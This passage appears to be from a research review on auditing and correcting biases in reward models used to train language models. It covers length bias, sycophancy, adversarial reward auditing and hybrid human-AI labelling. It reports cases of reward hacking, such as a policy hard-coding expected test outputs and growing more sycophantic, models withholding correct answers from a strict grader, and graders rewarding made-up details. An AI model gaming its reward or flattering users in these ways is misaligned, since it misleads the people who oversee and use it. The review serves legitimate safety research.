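Across the pooled answers to all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But when a reward model is used to choose an answer, it compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. Pooling can mislead because questions that call for long answers may also get higher scores.

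The corrected choices did slightly worse than the original ones with two reward models, winning 48.2% and 48.7% of comparisons. They did slightly better with two others, winning 50.4% and 51.2%. With one of the first two reward models, accuracy on mathematics problems also fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

A different correction, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), removes a pattern linked to length from the reward model's internal activations. It improved the choices of four reward models but worsened those of the fifth, which won only 46.2% of comparisons. Three of the researchers who ran this test also helped develop the correction, so an independent repeat would be useful.

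### When the change is a new grader

The theorems are about corrections to a reward, and the paper doesn't extend them to a change of grader, but the arithmetic carries over easily. In the example with four developers, suppose the original reward comes from human raters who like long answers, and the corrected one comes from an AI grader whose scores don't depend on length. The same four outcomes are possible, and a developer can't tell which one to expect by comparing the two graders on fixed answers.

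In practice, changing the grader alters several preferences at once. Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 penalized factual errors more heavily than crowdworkers did, while Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI graders, unlike people, favoured agreeable replies. A developer who replaced crowdworkers to improve accuracy could therefore end up with a more sycophantic policy. The developer isn't targeting a single bias, so "overcorrection" has no clear meaning here, but they still have to train one policy on each grader's labels and compare the policies' quality and biases. Lee and colleagues did part of this, but their test of harmlessness didn't measure usefulness.

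The choice of audit answers also determines the size of the correction. In one simulation, the reward depended on length and length squared. Lowering the average length of the audit answers by 1.5 standard deviations changed g from 1.0 to −1.4, so the correction began to reward length. The outcome changed from harmful substitution to contaminated success, although the starting policy and the original reward were the same.

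Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend designing the correction on at least two audit sets labelled by different kinds of annotator, for example people and AI judges, and comparing the resulting policies. If the outcomes differ, the developer learns that the correction depends on who labelled the data, but not which set to trust. Human labels aren't a neutral standard either. In a study the paper cites, three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate identical answers about mental health. The reliability of a single rating was 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. After interviewing the psychiatrists, the researchers traced the consistent differences between them to incompatible clinical approaches.

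### Testing the policy as well as the grader

A developer can test a correction's effect with the least compute by having the starting policy write many answers to each prompt, then comparing the ones that the old and new rewards select. A short training run takes more compute but comes closer to real use. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with at least two starting policies from different model families and judging quality with an evaluator that doesn't share the training reward's criteria. Estimating exposure before training can help a developer decide which known errors to look for first.

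Selecting among existing answers misses anything the starting policy almost never writes. A short training run misses faults that develop late, such as self-praise, which one policy took more than 400 steps to exploit. An AI judge may share errors with the training grader, even if the two come from different companies. The developer therefore needs a program, or an expert with enough time and sources, to check the answers to some of the prompts.

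### Tracking several biases at once

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that biases can move together. They trained a policy, the Hacker, to find answers that a reward model overrated, while training a classifier, the Auditor, to recognize those answers from the reward model's internal activations. A Hacker trained only to game coding tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs, also became 22.5% more sycophantic.

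Beigi and colleagues then used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training a new policy:

adjusted reward = reward × (estimated probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

γ sets how severe the reduction is. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of sycophancy from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the Auditor, the rate was 36.4% and the helpfulness score was almost the same (78.6 against 79.2). An Auditor trained on one fault also helped suppress others. But the main results for each experiment cover only the targeted bias and measures of usefulness, so they don't show whether some other bias grew.

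The Auditor may also overlook biases that the human raters shared, because of how Beigi and colleagues chose its examples of exploitation:

suspicion = (1 − alignment) × excess reward

Alignment measures how much the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. Excess reward measures how far its reward exceeds the preferred answer's. With an excess of 3, an answer with an alignment of 0.2 gets a suspicion score of 2.4, while one with an alignment of 0.9 gets only 0.3. If raters preferred flattering answers, a more flattering answer may have high alignment and look like a real improvement.

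Any list of biases to test for leaves out the ones nobody thought of. Testing for more biases catches more of them but also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repeating the test on new prompts would help separate real changes from chance. Averages can also hide a fault that affects few users, like the manipulation that Williams and colleagues found.

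### Reading high-scoring answers blind

People reading answers may notice a fault that isn't on any list of known biases. The developer can mix high-scoring answers from policies trained before and after the change, hide each answer's score and source, and ask readers to judge quality and describe anything odd. Readers who know that an answer scored well may look for reasons to agree with the score.

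High-scoring answers are a good place to look because a fault that earns reward should be more common there. Suppose a fault appears in 2% of all answers but 20% of the highest-scoring ones. A random sample of 20 answers would miss it 67% of the time, but a sample of 20 of the highest-scoring answers would miss it about 1% of the time.

A sample of high-scoring answers contains few of the good answers that the grader rejects. Yue and Vance's models, for example, learned to withhold correct answers that a strict grader had doubted, which a reader would discover only by looking at the refusals. The developer should therefore include some low-scoring and randomly chosen answers. Readers can also miss persuasive mistakes, habits that look harmless in a single answer, and traits that pass from grader to policy through unrelated text.

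### Inferring principles from the labels

*Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) describes Inverse Constitutional AI, a method for finding suspected biases in the labels themselves. It reverses Constitutional AI, which uses principles to produce labels, by looking for a short list of principles that would reproduce existing labels. A language model proposes principles that could explain individual choices, the method merges similar ones, and a model then applies each principle to the labelled pairs to see how often it reproduces the recorded choice.

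Lamparth and colleagues cite figures from an earlier paper on the method by Findeis and colleagues. A principle of choosing the longer answer matched 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, another preference dataset. A principle of preferring neutrality to information matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena, where people more often chose the opposite. A bias found in one set of human labels may therefore be absent or reversed in another.

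When an AI grader replaces human raters, the developer can have both label the same pairs, then test the same principles on both sets of labels. If "choose the more agreeable answer" reproduces half of the human choices and 80% of the AI grader's, the developer should measure bias towards agreement in the trained policy. Findeis also describes Feedback Forensics, a toolkit that compares the personality traits favoured by experts, non-experts and language models.

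This method examines labels, so like other audits, it can't show what a policy will learn. A principle may also reproduce choices without being the reason for them. For example, longer answers are often more informative, so a principle that favors length may reproduce choices that were based on how informative the answers were. Because a language model proposes and applies the principles, the method could miss a bias that the model can't describe. Principles with modest scores still deserve attention, because training can turn a slight preference into consistent behavior.

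### Dividing the labels between people and AI

A developer can have people label some pairs of answers and an AI model label the rest. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, collected both kinds of label for about 10,000 pairs. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of labels, then chose the mixture with the best predicted performance. The resulting reward models did better on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, than those trained on either kind of label alone. Prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels.

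RewardBench is a fixed audit set, so a mixture that does well on it could still move a bias in the trained policy. Miranda and colleagues also used the reward models to pick from several answers, which is closer to training, and the mixture still did better, though by a smaller margin. Neither test would reveal a habit that the policy develops over hundreds of training steps.

*RLTHF*, the 2025 study in which GPT-4o's labels did worse than human ones on dialogue, also tested a mix of AI and human labelling. It used a reward model's scores to find pairs the AI had probably mislabelled and sent those to people. The paper reports matching the results of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. This method can miss errors that the AI makes consistently, because a reward model trained on the AI's labels may learn the same errors and score those pairs confidently. Sending people a random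 sample as well would help catch these errors. If the AI grader is consistently wrong on 1% of pairs, a random sample of 2,000 should contain about 20 of them.

Combining people and AI models doesn't guarantee an unbiased reward. The reward model in the length-penalty experiment came from a project in which people and AI models curated the labels together. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit that tested 17 features suspected of biasing this reward model. It favoured 10 that a leading AI judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. Although the audit used an AI judge as its standard, few people would defend those three features.

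### Helping people to rate

AI models can also point out mistakes and leave the final judgment to people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to critique code. For code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

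The critic addresses the weakness that Wen and colleagues examined, since a hurried rater is likely to miss a wrong step in a convincing answer. But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so they did more than approve its output.

If raters start to accept every critique, their labels effectively become AI labels, and the AI model's blind spots pass into the reward. A developer can check for this by withholding critiques from a random share of answers and by including some false critiques of answers known to be correct. Neither check would catch a mistake that both the critic and the rater miss.

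How the developer trains the assistant also matters. In the more recent experiment by Shu and colleagues, people decided more accurately with explanations from an assistant trained on human decisions than with explanations from one trained on an AI grader's preferences. Developers should therefore reward a critic for making raters more accurate rather than for writing critiques that a grader rates as convincing.

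Tools such as web search and code execution can give a rater evidence that doesn't depend on another model's opinion. Findeis tested them with AI annotators on factual, mathematical and coding tasks and found that the tools often, but not always, improved the labels. They help most when an answer contains something that can be looked up or run, and are less useful for judging whether it is padded or sycophantic.
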